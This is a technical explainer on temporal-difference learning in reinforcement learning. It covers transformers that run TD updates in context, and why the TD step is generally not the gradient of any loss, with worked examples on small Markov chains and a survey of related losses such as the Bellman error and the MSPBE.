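# In-context temporal-difference learning and update rules that are not the gradient of any loss

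## Value estimates, TD updates and learning inside a forward pass

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. It estimates the long-run reward that will follow from each situation a system can be in. After every step, it moves the estimate for the old situation toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the new situation. Richard Sutton set out TD learning in 1988, and it remains a standard method.

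Programmers usually write the TD rule explicitly, and a computer applies it to stored numbers. Since 2024, researchers have also found the rule inside transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Given a record of states and rewards, some of these networks compute value estimates by steps that match TD. They do this during the forward pass, the run from input to output, without changing any of their parameters.

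Most learning rules in machine learning reduce some measure of error, and that measure defines the rule's objective. The TD step, however, is in general not the negative gradient of any function, so it is unclear what a network that performs TD updates while processing its input minimises, if anything.

### Values and the TD rule

The setting is a Markov reward process, which consists of a set of states, a probability for each move from one state to the next, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one. Reinforcement learning more often starts from a Markov decision process, in which an agent also chooses actions. If the agent follows a fixed policy (its rule for choosing actions), averaging over those actions gives a Markov reward process. Policy evaluation is the task of estimating values under a fixed policy.

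The value of a state is the expected total of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less:

v(s) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, starting from s.

Suppose a shop alternates between two states, Day and Night. It earns a reward of 1 when it leaves Day and 0 when it leaves Night, and γ is 0.9. Then v(Day) = 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is about 5.26, and v(Night) is 0.9 times that, about 4.74.

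A table with one entry per state is practical for a shop with two states but not for a problem with billions. The simplest alternative is a linear value estimate. A short list of numbers φ(s), called features, describes each state s, and the estimate is w·φ(s), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Learning changes the weights w. Because states share these weights, an update from experience in one state also shifts the estimates for others.

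Suppose the shop has features φ(Day) = (1, 0) and φ(Night) = (1, 1), and the current weights are w = (2, 1). The estimates are then 2 for Day and 3 for Night, both too low.

The basic TD rule, TD(0), works on one transition at a time. When the process moves from s to s′ with reward R, the rule first computes the TD error,

δ = R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s),

and then changes the weights by a small multiple of that error times the features of the state just left:

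w ← w + α δ φ(s),

where α is the step size. For the shop's move from Day to Night, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7. With α = 0.1 the weights change by 0.17 × (1, 0), to (2.17, 1). The estimate for Day rises to 2.17. The estimate for Night rises too, to 3.17, since both states use the first weight.

This update can be made before the shop's later earnings are known. A Monte Carlo method, the main alternative, has to wait for them because it moves the estimate toward the return, the discounted total of the rewards that followed. TD uses its current estimate in place of the part of the return that has not happened yet, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets learning start after one step, and in practice TD has usually learned faster than Monte Carlo on random processes. It is also the reason the TD update is not the gradient of any loss.

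Transformers that process a whole record at once run a batch version of the rule. Batch TD, as Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, write it, computes the TD error for each of the n transitions in a record under the same weights, averages the resulting changes, and only then moves:

w ← w + (α/n) Σ δᵢ φ(sᵢ).

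Then it goes over the same record again with the new weights. Suppose the shop's record holds one move from Day to Night and one back. At w = (2, 1), the first move contributes 1.7 × (1, 0). The second has TD error 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 and contributes −1.2 × (1, 1). Their average is (0.25, −0.6), so a step size of 0.1 takes the weights to (2.025, 0.94). The estimate for Night drops from 3 to 2.965, away from its true value of 4.74. This happens because its target depends on the estimate for Day, which is still far too low. The estimate for Night recovers only after many sweeps have raised the estimate for Day.

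For linear estimates, the average change, or mean update, has the form g(w) = b − Aw, where the vector b is the average of reward times features and the matrix A is the average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ, the table of all products between the entries of the two vectors. The TD fixed point is the set of weights at which g(w) is zero. The shop's fixed point, roughly (5.26, −0.53), gives both true values exactly. With fewer features than states, the fixed point usually gives only approximate values. As Xie and colleagues recount, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that the weights of linear TD converge to the fixed point.

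### Why TD is only a semi-gradient method

A loss is a function that assigns a single number to each setting of the weights, and lower is better. Its gradient is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction.

If the value of state s had a fixed target y, the natural loss would be ½(y − w·φ(s))², and its gradient descent step would be α(y − w·φ(s))φ(s). Replacing y with R + γ w·φ(s′) gives the TD(0) update. This new target depends on w, but TD(0) differentiates only the current state's estimate and treats the next state's estimate as a constant, which is why textbooks call it a "semi-gradient" method.

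In the shop example, the target was 3.7 before the update from Day to Night. The update raised Night's estimate to 3.17, which raised the target to 3.853. The error therefore shrank only from 1.7 to 1.683, but it would have shrunk to 1.53 if the target had been fixed.

The squared TD error, ½δ², is a loss, and descending its full gradient replaces φ(s) in the TD update with φ(s) − γφ(s′). This rule is called the residual gradient, and *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) presents it alongside TD. On the same transition, it moves the shop's weights to (2.017, 0.847) and cuts the TD error to about 1.56, mostly by lowering Night's estimate to 2.86, which is closer to what Day's low estimate implies but further from the truth. TD and the residual gradient are therefore different algorithms, and a loss that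 explains one does not automatically explain the other.

TD could still follow the gradient of some less obvious function. For the shop, the average update does, because its matrix A happens to be symmetric, which makes the update the downhill direction of a quadratic. A cycle of three states is enough to make A asymmetric.

### Two kinds of learning in one network

Pretraining sets a transformer's parameters before anyone uses it. For a large language model, this means adjusting billions of numbers using an enormous body of text. Even if the parameters then stay fixed, the network may get better at a new task when its input includes examples of that task. This is called in-context learning. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed that the network encodes a smaller model in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes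 while running) and updates that model as new examples appear.

On this account, the model has two sets of weights. Pretraining changes the parameters, θ, while the in-context update changes an implicit estimate that exists only during the forward pass, such as the w of a linear value function. Each set may have its own learning rule and loss, so what is true of one may not be true of the other.

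The same split applies when the context is a history of states, actions and rewards. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment by Laskin and colleagues with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown rewards. The best options in the test problems were the opposite of those in pretraining. The agent still improved as its history grew, even though its parameters were frozen. An agent that had only memorised which options were best in pretraining would have kept choosing badly, so the agent must have been learning from the history in its forward pass.

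A transformer's input is a sequence of vectors, called tokens, which exchange information mostly in the attention layers. An attention layer multiplies each token by three matrices learned in pretraining to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value (unrelated to the value of a state). To update one token, the layer takes the inner product of that token's query with every token's key. The softmax function turns these inner products into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies the weighted sum of the value vectors by another matrix and adds the result to the token.

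Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. If two tokens have values 2 and 3 and scores 2 and 3, softmax gives them weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, so the output is about 2.73, and it would stay between 2 and 3 whatever the scores were. Linear attention returns 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. Many learning rules consist of sums of products, which is why most of the theory concerns linear attention.

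### Regression in the prompt, where the loss is known

The comparison between attention and learning rules took off with linear regression, the task of fitting a linear function to examples. A prompt holds pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x whose y the network must predict. The squared error of weights w over the prompt is ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one gradient descent step with step size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input is

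w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

This is linear attention. The xᵢ are the keys, x is the query, the yᵢ are the values, and one of the layer's matrices includes the factor η. With examples x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (1, 1), y₂ = 3, a new input (2, 1) and η = 0.1, the gradient step gives w = (0.5, 0.3) and a prediction of 1.3. The attention layer computes the same prediction as 0.1 × (2 × 2 + 3 × 3) = 1.3, without computing w.

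*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) represents a gradient step as a change to the data instead of the weights. A gradient step changes the prediction for each yᵢ. Subtracting that change from yᵢ and keeping the old weights leaves the same errors as keeping yᵢ and using the new weights. One linear attention layer can do the subtraction for all the examples at once, and the same operation updates the prediction stored in the query token. The next layer takes a gradient step on the adjusted targets, so a stack of K layers can carry out K steps.

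A construction like this shows only that suitable parameters exist. Akyürek and colleagues constructed parameters for a gradient step and for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and found that the predictions of trained transformers closely match those of least squares. Matching predictions don't show whether the network uses the constructed method. Von Oswald and colleagues examined the parameters too. They trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs per prompt, and trained it only to predict the query's output. Over 10,000 fresh tasks, the trained layer did exactly as well as one gradient step with the best possible step size. Its parameters matched the construction apart from a difference in scale, and averaging the two sets of parameters left the loss unchanged. When inputs were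 larger than those in the training range, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that when a single layer of linear attention is pretrained on random linear regression data, the parameters with the lowest possible pretraining loss implement one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

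Trained networks match gradient descent less closely as they become more realistic. Trained stacks of several layers beat plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour only with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer network, this variant required tuning two numbers per layer. Networks with softmax attention still matched after small changes to the architecture, but less closely. The construction also needs each xᵢ to share a token with its yᵢ, which ordinary text does not provide. However, a two-layer network with softmax in its first layer seemed to learn to pair them itself, and then took one gradient step.

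Any linear attention layer is formally equivalent to a linear model after some gradient descent, because sums of value-key products have the same form as accumulated gradient steps. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) argues that this equivalence does not by itself determine the loss or the dataset. In the regression work both are explicit, since the researchers chose the task and checked the parameters. The loss is the squared error over the examples in the prompt, and anyone can compute it at the implicit weights after each layer to see whether it falls.

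Wang, Blaser and colleagues built a linear transformer whose successive layers carry out successive batch TD steps, and found that training can produce it. The explanation that worked for regression does not transfer to this case because, as they point out, TD "is not equivalent to gradient descent". The prompt contains rewards and next states but no correct values to serve as yᵢ, and each layer computes its targets from the estimate it is about to change. One could use the squared TD error as a loss for such a prompt, but its gradient gives a different update rule. The remaining questions are whether some function of the implicit weights w has the TD step as its downhill direction and, if none does, in what weaker sense a network that runs TD on its context could still be minimising something.

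## TD on a three-state cycle: an update that is no function's gradient

A loss whose downhill direction is the TD step would have to pass a test from ordinary calculus.

### The symmetry test

If an update g(w) to several weights is minus the gradient of a smooth loss L, its i-th component is −∂L/∂wᵢ. The derivative of that component with respect to another weight wⱼ is −∂²L/∂wⱼ∂wᵢ. The order of the two derivatives doesn't matter for a smooth loss, so ∂gᵢ/∂wⱼ must equal ∂gⱼ/∂wᵢ for every pair of weights, which means the matrix of partial derivatives of g must be symmetric. If the two derivatives differ for even one pair, g is not minus the gradient of any smooth loss.

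The test works in the other direction too. If the matrix is symmetric at every point of weight space, a loss exists, and adding up the update along straight lines from the origin recovers it. (Both directions assume the usual distance between weights, since a different metric changes which direction is steepest.)

The mean update g(w) = b − Aw has Jacobian −A at every w, so it is the gradient of some function if and only if A is symmetric.

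### Where A comes from

Let row s of a matrix Φ hold the features of state s, so that Φw lists the estimates for all states. Let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′, and let R list the expected reward on leaving each state. Under weights w, the average TD errors on leaving the states are

R + γPΦw − Φw = R − (I − γP)Φw,

where I is the identity matrix. TD multiplies each error by the features of the state just left. State s also comes up only a fraction μ(s) of the time in the long run. With these fractions on the diagonal of a matrix D, the mean update is

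g(w) = ΦᵀD(R − (I − γP)Φw),

which gives b = ΦᵀDR and A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ.

D is symmetric, so any asymmetry in A comes from DP. The (s, s′) entry of DP is μ(s)P(s, s′), the long-run frequency of transitions from s to s′. When every state has its own weight, entries (i, j) and (j, i) of A differ by γ times the difference between the frequencies of transitions from i to j and from j to i.

### Three states in a ring

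The simplest chain with one-way traffic is a ring in which state 1 always leads to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The chain spends a third of its time in each state. Give the states one-hot features, φ(1) = (1, 0, 0), φ(2) = (0, 1, 0) and φ(3) = (0, 0, 1), so that each weight is simply the estimate for one state. With γ = 0.9, the components of the mean update are

g₁ = b₁ − 0.333w₁ + 0.3w₂

g₂ = b₂ − 0.333w₂ + 0.3w₃

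g₃ = b₃ − 0.333w₃ + 0.3w₁.

Entry (1, 2) of A is −0.3, and entry (2, 1) is 0. Raising the estimate for state 2 raises the target for state 1, but raising the estimate for state 1 does not change the update for state 2. No loss has a gradient with this one-sided dependence. This holds for any rewards, because rewards affect only b.

The residual gradient is the gradient of a function, the squared TD error. On the move from 1 to 2, that error depends on both estimates, so descending it changes w₂ as well as w₁. The TD step makes the same change to w₁ but leaves w₂ fixed. Lee and He (2019) note in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* that this step is not the true gradient of any objective.

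We can show that g is not the gradient of any function by integrating it around a closed loop in weight space. We hold w₃ at 0, move (w₁, w₂) around the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back, and integrate the component of g in the direction of travel. If g were minus the gradient of a loss, the integral along each side would equal the drop in that loss, and the four drops would sum to zero because the path ends where it started.

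The bottom side contributes b₁ − 0.167 and the right side b₂ − 0.167. On the top side, w₂ is 1, which makes g₁ larger by 0.3. The walk runs backwards there, so the contribution is −(b₁ − 0.167 + 0.3). The left side contributes −(b₂ − 0.167), and the total is −0.3. A loss would have to be 0.3 higher each time the walk returned to its starting point, which is impossible.

### Convergence without a loss

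TD still finds the right values on the ring. Let e be the gap between the current weights and the TD fixed point. A batch update over one full lap with step size α replaces e with e − αAe, so the eigenvalues of A determine whether the gap shrinks to zero. They are 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i.

The first eigenvalue corresponds to an error that all three estimates share. The complex pair corresponds to differences between the estimates, and its imaginary part means that the update rotates those differences while shrinking them. The target for state 3 contains the estimate for state 1, so an excess at state 1 spreads to state 3 and then to state 2. With α = 0.1, the excess takes about 77 sweeps to move from state 1 to state 3, and by then it has shrunk to about 2% of its original size. The estimates spiral inwards so steeply that a plot would show little more than a bend. The shared error is still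 at 77% of its starting size after those 77 sweeps.

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss cannot spiral, because its update matrix is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. But an update that does not spiral may still not be the gradient of any loss. Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, work through the two-weight case and find that a small antisymmetric part, which means the update has no loss, leaves both eigenvalues real.

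They also prove that such an iteration converges if every eigenvalue has a positive real part and the step size stays below a limit that depends on the eigenvalues. For the ring, the limit is about 3.2. Their larger claim is that the antisymmetric part helps explain TD's speed, because it tends to raise the smallest real part, which determines how fast the slowest errors shrink. The ring is too regular to show this effect, because deleting the antisymmetric part of A leaves the real parts unchanged. TD still removes the shared error on the ring ten times as fast as the residual gradient does at the same small step size, because the residual gradient's eigenvalue for that error is only 0.0033.

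The positive real parts depend on weighting each state by how often the chain visits it. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms* (Maei, 2011) reproduces a seven-state example by Leemon Baird in which the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. All rewards are zero and the estimates are linear, but the learned weights grow without limit.

### When TD does follow a gradient

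With a single weight, A is one number, so it is trivially symmetric. More generally, any smooth update of a single parameter is the derivative of some function, though that function may be useless as a loss. In a well-known example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, each of three states either stays put or passes to the next one around a ring, each with probability ½. A single parameter moves the value estimates along a spiral. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the estimates would approach them if the parameter decreased forever. TD instead increases it forever. TD is descending a function of that parameter, but the function keeps decreasing as the estimates get worse. Whether an update is the gradient of a loss therefore does not determine whether it converges.

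Setting γ to 0 removes the next state from the target. A is then ΦᵀDΦ, which is symmetric, and TD becomes the least-mean-squares rule for predicting the immediate reward, as Maei notes.

A third exception is TD(1), one end of a family of rules called TD(λ). These rules use each new TD error to adjust the estimates for earlier states as well, with less effect on states further back. TD(0) adjusts only the state just left. At λ = 1, only the discount reduces the effect on earlier states. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) shows why this restores a gradient when the task is to predict the final outcome of a sequence. The gap between an early prediction and the outcome is the sum of the later changes in prediction. If the weights stay fixed until the sequence ends, applying each change to every earlier state adds up to the same update that the Widrow–Hoff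 rule (least mean squares) would make using the outcome itself.

Fairbank and Alonso write that, for a fixed policy, TD(λ) is true gradient descent when λ = 1 "and only then". Only λ = 1 guarantees this for every chain, but TD(0) can also be a gradient method on particular chains.

A k-step rule falls between TD(0) and waiting for the whole return. It adds up k actual rewards before using an estimate, which replaces γP with (γP)ᵏ in the formula for A. On the ring, the largest gap between mirrored entries of A is 0.3 for one step, 0.27 for two, 0 for three and 0.219 for four. It is 0 at three steps because the target then uses the estimate of the state being updated. On any chain the gap approaches 0 as k grows, and Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, point out that the limit is the Monte Carlo method, which is gradient descent.

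The broadest exception is the reversible chain, in which μ(s)P(s, s′) = μ(s′)P(s′, s) for every pair of states. DP is then symmetric, and so is A for any choice of features. Every two-state chain without an end state is reversible, because moves from Day to Night must alternate with moves from Night to Day. This is why the shop's mean update was a gradient. If the walker on the three-state ring moves forward with probability p and backward otherwise, the loop total becomes −0.3(2p − 1), which is zero at p = ½ and only −0.06 at p = 0.6.

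Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, extends this to estimates that are not linear in the weights, such as those of a neural network. Let f(s) be the error of the estimate for state s. On a reversible chain, the mean TD update is minus half the gradient of

(1 − γ) × average of f(s)² + γ × ½ × average of (f(s′) − f(s))²,

where the first average runs over states and the second over transitions, both at their long-run frequencies. The second term penalises errors that differ between neighbouring states.

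The proof matches two sets of terms in the gradient of this loss. The first multiplies the current state's slope by the next state's error, and the second multiplies the next state's slope by the current state's error. TD computes only the first set. If transitions from s to s′ are as common as transitions from s′ to s, the two sets have the same average, so the first is enough to give the correct gradient on average. On other chains, computing the second set would require the true values or samples of what preceded each state.

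Ollivier acknowledges that reversibility is restrictive. It requires that the process can undo every move, and it depends on the environment as well as the policy. It suits navigation problems, where an agent moves between neighbouring locations and can always go back.

Some irreversible chains are also closer to reversible than others. Brandfonbrener and Bruna attribute the "spinning" of TD to the antisymmetric part of D(I − γP), and define a coefficient that is infinite for a reversible chain and falls as the spinning grows. For the one-way ring it is about 7.9. They prove that TD reaches the true values from any starting point, even with nonlinear estimates, if the condition number of a certain matrix always stays below the coefficient. This matrix describes how an update aimed at one state's estimate changes the others. For a table with one weight per state, the condition number is 1,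 well below the coefficient. However, the theorem requires at least as many weights as states, which excludes most cases where people want approximation.

*Gradient Flow Approximations in Temporal Difference Learning*, by Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard, studies how close TD comes to a gradient on irreversible chains when the estimates are nonlinear. *Bounds on Spectral Gaps for Non-Reversible Markov Chains* (2026) is motivated in part by the question of when TD(λ) stays stable on such chains.

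### What the published proofs cover

One section of Sutton's 1988 paper starts from gradient descent on a squared error, replaces the unknown target with the next prediction, and describes the resulting direction as an approximation to steepest descent. The paper also contains the fact that undermines this gradient interpretation of TD.

A few pages earlier, the convergence proof for linear TD(0) uses the matrix D(I − Q), where Q holds the transition probabilities among states that do not end the sequence and D holds the expected number of visits to each. Sutton remarks that this matrix "is not symmetric" and works around the problem by showing that the sum of the matrix and its transpose is positive definite. From this he derives that the matrix's eigenvalues have positive real parts. The section on gradient descent does not mention the asymmetry.

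This asymmetry arises even in a balanced random walk if the walk has an end. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of five states in a row, steps left or right with equal probability, and stops when it steps off either end. On average, it visits the middle state three times and each neighbour of the middle twice. It therefore steps from the middle to the left neighbour 1.5 times per run but back only once. The difference is 0.5 because half the runs exit on the left.

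Maei credits a 1993 paper by Barnard with the explicit argument that TD is not the gradient of any function, and gives a short version. Suppose the linear TD(0) update δφ were the gradient of some function J, where φ holds the features of the current state and φ′ those of the next. Differentiating component j with respect to weight i gives (γφ′ᵢ − φᵢ)φⱼ, and swapping i and j gives (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)φᵢ. These would have to be equal because they are the same second derivative of J taken in either order, but they generally differ, so J cannot exist.

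This argument concerns the update from one sampled transition. Its matrix is symmetric only if γ is 0, φ is zero, or φ′ is a multiple of φ, and few transitions meet any of these conditions. Later papers cite Maei for the mean update, but the argument doesn't establish that case, because asymmetries can cancel in an average. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, say only that the matrix of the mean update is non-symmetric "in some cases". They also find a function that the mean update nearly descends. An example such as the ring shows that the mean update can also fail to be the gradient of any function.

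In the shop example, the asymmetries cancel on average. With the features φ(Day) = (1, 0) and φ(Night) = (1, 1), the matrix for the move from Day to Night has −0.9 in entry (1, 2) and 0 in entry (2, 1). For the move back, these entries are 1 and 0.1. Neither matrix is symmetric, but their average is, with 0.05 in both entries. The average TD update is therefore a gradient descent step, although the update for each individual move is not.

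### What a short context changes

A transformer that runs batch TD on its context averages over the transitions in that context, so the symmetry test applies to the matrix computed from those transitions. With one-hot features, this matrix is symmetric only if each transition appears as often as its reverse, which a reversible chain guarantees only in the long run.

If the shop's record runs Day, Night, Day, Night, it contains two moves from Day to Night and one from Night to Day. Entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) of its matrix differ (−0.267 and 0.033), so batch TD on this record is not gradient descent on any loss, even though the underlying chain is reversible. The eigenvalues, 0.148 and 0.285, are real and positive, so the weights converge without spiralling. They converge to the true values because the shop's fixed point makes the TD error zero on both kinds of move.

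How quickly the imbalance fades depends on the shape of the chain. Between two states, the counts of transitions in the two directions differ by at most one in an unbroken record, so with one-hot features the gap between the mirrored entries is at most γ/n after n transitions. The same holds for each pair of neighbours along a line. On a ring, a fair random walk can circle repeatedly, and its net displacement after n steps is typically about √n, so the gap shrinks only like 0.3/√n. After 30 transitions the gap is about 0.05, while the entries are around −0.15.

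Sutton also proved that, with a small enough step size, repeated TD(0) sweeps over a finite set of sequences converge to the values that would be correct if the observed transition frequencies were the true probabilities. His proof assumes that each sequence ends in an outcome and that the features of the observed states are linearly independent, and it groups the updates by how many times each transition occurs. On the same data, the Widrow–Hoff rule converges to the predictions with the smallest squared error against the observed outcomes. These predictions usually differ from TD(0)'s. A network that runs enough TD steps on its context therefore evaluates the chain described by the transition frequencies in that context. If the context contains more transitions in one direction than the other, the network's updates generally don't follow the gradient of any function of its implicit weights.

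## Losses that TD resembles without descending

An update rule can be closely related to a loss without following its gradient. It may converge to the loss's minimum along a different path, or it may follow the gradient of a loss that changes at every step. Researchers have linked TD to several losses in these ways. These losses have their minima at different weights, as a small example shows.

### Three minimisers on one ring

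In the same one-way ring, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on leaving state 1 and no other rewards, the true values are 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. This time the states have a single feature, φ = (1, 2, 3), so the estimates are w, 2w and 3w for a single weight w. No w gets all three values right, so any choice of w trades off errors between states.

The most obvious loss is the mean squared value error, the average over states of the squared gap between estimate and true value. Minimizing it is ordinary regression, and the minimum is at w = 1.402. An algorithm that learns from single transitions cannot descend this loss directly, because it does not have the true values.

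The mean squared Bellman error does not require the true values. It measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The loss squares the average TD error on leaving each state, then averages the squares over states. On the ring, the three TD errors are 1 + 0.8w, 0.7w and −2.1w, and the sum of their squares is smallest at w = −0.144.

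TD's fixed point is the weight at which the TD errors, each multiplied by its state's feature, sum to zero. Here that sum is 1 − 4.1w, so the fixed point is w = 0.244, which is neither of the two weights above. The last column of the table gives a third loss, the MSPBE, which is zero at this weight.

| Weight | Estimates for states 1, 2, 3 | Value error | Bellman error | MSPBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
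| 1.402 | 1.40, 2.80, 4.21 | 2.02 | 4.71 | 0.537 |
| 0.244 | 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 | 8.28 | 0.573 | 0 |
| −0.144 | −0.14, −0.29, −0.43 | 13.18 | 0.295 | 0.060 |

The minimiser of the Bellman error gives every state a negative value here, although no reward is negative, and its value error is worse than the 11.19 that comes from estimating zero everywhere. This happens because the feature makes state 2's estimate always twice state 1's. Raising w therefore raises the target for state 1 faster than it raises the estimate, and the TD error at state 1 grows.

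If TD starts from w = 1.402 and takes small steps, the value error quadruples on the way to the fixed point. If it starts from −0.144, the Bellman error nearly doubles. With only one weight, TD does descend some function, here a parabola centred on 0.244, but that function is neither of these losses.

The value error at the TD fixed point is still bounded. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, proves a bound, and a short argument gives one version of it. The argument measures distance by weighting each state by how often the chain visits it. Replacing value estimates with their TD targets then shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, and projecting the targets onto what the features can represent never increases it. The difference between the fixed point's estimates and the true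 values has two orthogonal parts. No choice of feature weights could remove the first part, and its mean square is the smallest possible value error. The second part has a mean square at most γ² times that of the whole difference. The value error at the fixed point is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ²) times the smallest possible one, or 5.26 times for γ = 0.9. On the ring the ratio is 4.1.

### The Bellman error and the residual gradient

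The residual gradient descends the squared TD error. Baird (1995) proposed it in *Residual Algorithms* as an alternative to TD with the guarantees of gradient descent. On a deterministic chain such as the ring, the squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error. If the next state is random, the squared Bellman error is the square of the average TD error over next states, and the average of the squared TD errors is larger by the variance of the target.

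Lee and He point out that an unbiased sampled gradient step on the Bellman error needs two independent next states drawn from the same state, which an agent moving through the world once cannot get. With one sample, the residual gradient descends the mean squared TD error instead, and that loss's variance term distorts the learned values.

*Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with no discounting. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. B always ends with a reward of 1 and C with 0, so the true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0, which TD finds. The squared TD error is smaller for the estimates ½, ¾ and ¼, because they split the error from the random move out of A across two transitions. Each transition then has an error of size ¼, and the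 squared errors add up to ⅛ per episode. The true values give a single error of size ½, which is ¼ when squared. The residual gradient therefore pulls the estimates for B and C towards the estimate for A.

Two independent samples fix this case, but not a slight variation in which A is really two states, A₁ and A₂, with identical features. A₁ always leads to B and A₂ always leads to C. Nothing is random after the start, so a second sample would only repeat the first, and the Bellman error itself is smallest at ¾ and ¼. The two versions produce the same data on features and rewards but have different Bellman-error minimisers, so no algorithm can find the minimiser from that data alone. The same limit applies to a transformer whose prompt lists features rather than the underlying states.

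### The projected error and gradient-TD

The trouble in the split example comes from counting errors that the features cannot fix. The estimates for A₁ and A₂ must be equal, so their separate Bellman errors will never vanish. Sutton and colleagues therefore project the TD targets onto the nearest value estimates that the features can represent, and measure only the distance from the current estimates to that projection. This is the mean squared projected Bellman error, or MSPBE. In terms of the mean update it is

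MSPBE(w) = g(w)ᵀ C⁻¹ g(w),

where C = ΦᵀDΦ is the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. Since C⁻¹ is positive definite, the MSPBE is zero exactly where the mean update is zero, at the TD fixed point. In the split example it is smallest at the correct values for B and C.

TD thus ends at the minimum of the MSPBE but does not follow its gradient. Half the negative gradient of the MSPBE is AᵀC⁻¹g(w), while the TD direction is g(w). On the ring with one feature, AᵀC⁻¹ is the number 0.29, so the two point the same way. With several weights, AᵀC⁻¹ is a matrix that generally changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

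Algorithms that do descend the MSPBE go by the name of gradient-TD. Their difficulty is that AᵀC⁻¹g(w) is a product of averages, and one transition cannot give an unbiased sample of a product. The solution is a second list of numbers, h, which tracks C⁻¹g(w) over many transitions. After each transition, the algorithm GTD2 makes the changes

h ← h + β(δ − h·φ(s))φ(s)

w ← w + α(h·φ(s))(φ(s) − γφ(s′)).

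The first line is regression, with h learning to predict the TD error from the features. The second uses that prediction where the residual gradient would use the TD error itself. A sister algorithm, TDC, arranges the same gradient differently:

w ← w + αδφ(s) − αγ(h·φ(s))φ(s′).

The first term of the TDC update is the ordinary TD step, and the second is a correction. If h starts at zero and learns slowly, TDC's early updates are almost the same as TD's.

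Sutton, Maei and Szepesvári (2008) introduced the first algorithm of this family in *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. It descends the squared length of g(w), without the C⁻¹. All of these methods were designed to converge on off-policy data, meaning data from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The early proofs assumed independently drawn transitions. In *On Convergence of some Gradient-based Temporal-Differences Algorithms for Off-Policy Learning*, Yu (2017) extended these proofs to the correlated transitions of a single run.

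Although these algorithms follow a true gradient, people still mostly use TD, which is not the gradient of any loss. In the 2009 experiments, which included a Go program with a million features, TDC learned about as fast as TD. But *Gradient Descent Temporal Difference-difference Learning* (Zhu and Murray, 2022) reports that the family tends to converge much more slowly than TD, and that this is why practitioners seldom use it.

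### A loss that changes at every step

There is a way to make each TD step an honest gradient step, which is to stop the target from moving. Write the loss with two sets of weights, θ for the target and w for the estimate:

H(θ, w) = ½ × average over s of (expected R + γ θ·φ(s′) − w·φ(s))².

With θ fixed, this is a regression problem. Its downhill direction in w, at w = θ, is the mean TD update. So TD takes one gradient step on H(θ, ·), copies the new weights into θ, and starts again on a new loss. Lee and He describe TD this way in a remark, and *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on that description.

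On the ring, the loss with the target frozen at θ is smallest at w = (1 + 9.9θ)/14. Starting from θ = 0, repeatedly minimizing this loss and setting θ to the result gives 0.071, 0.122 and 0.158, and each round cuts the distance to the fixed point, 0.244, by 29%. Ordinary TD moves only a small part of the way to each minimum before it refreshes the target, but it ends at the same fixed point.

TD can lower each successive loss without lowering a fixed one. H(w, w) is half the Bellman error, which rises steadily as w moves from −0.144 to 0.244. Each step on that path lowers the loss for the current target, but updating the target then raises the loss by more than the step lowered it.

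Any update rule is a gradient step on some loss if the loss can change at every step. For example, each step's loss could be a quadratic centred on the parameters the rule is about to produce. The frozen-target loss is more informative because it has the same meaning at every step (fit these targets) and depends on θ in a known way.

It also gives a second interpretation of the MSPBE. By Pythagoras, refitting w perfectly while the target stays frozen at the current weights lowers H by exactly half the MSPBE. The rest of H comes from the part of the targets that the features cannot represent. At the TD fixed point on the ring, the Bellman error is still 0.573, and refitting cannot remove any of it.

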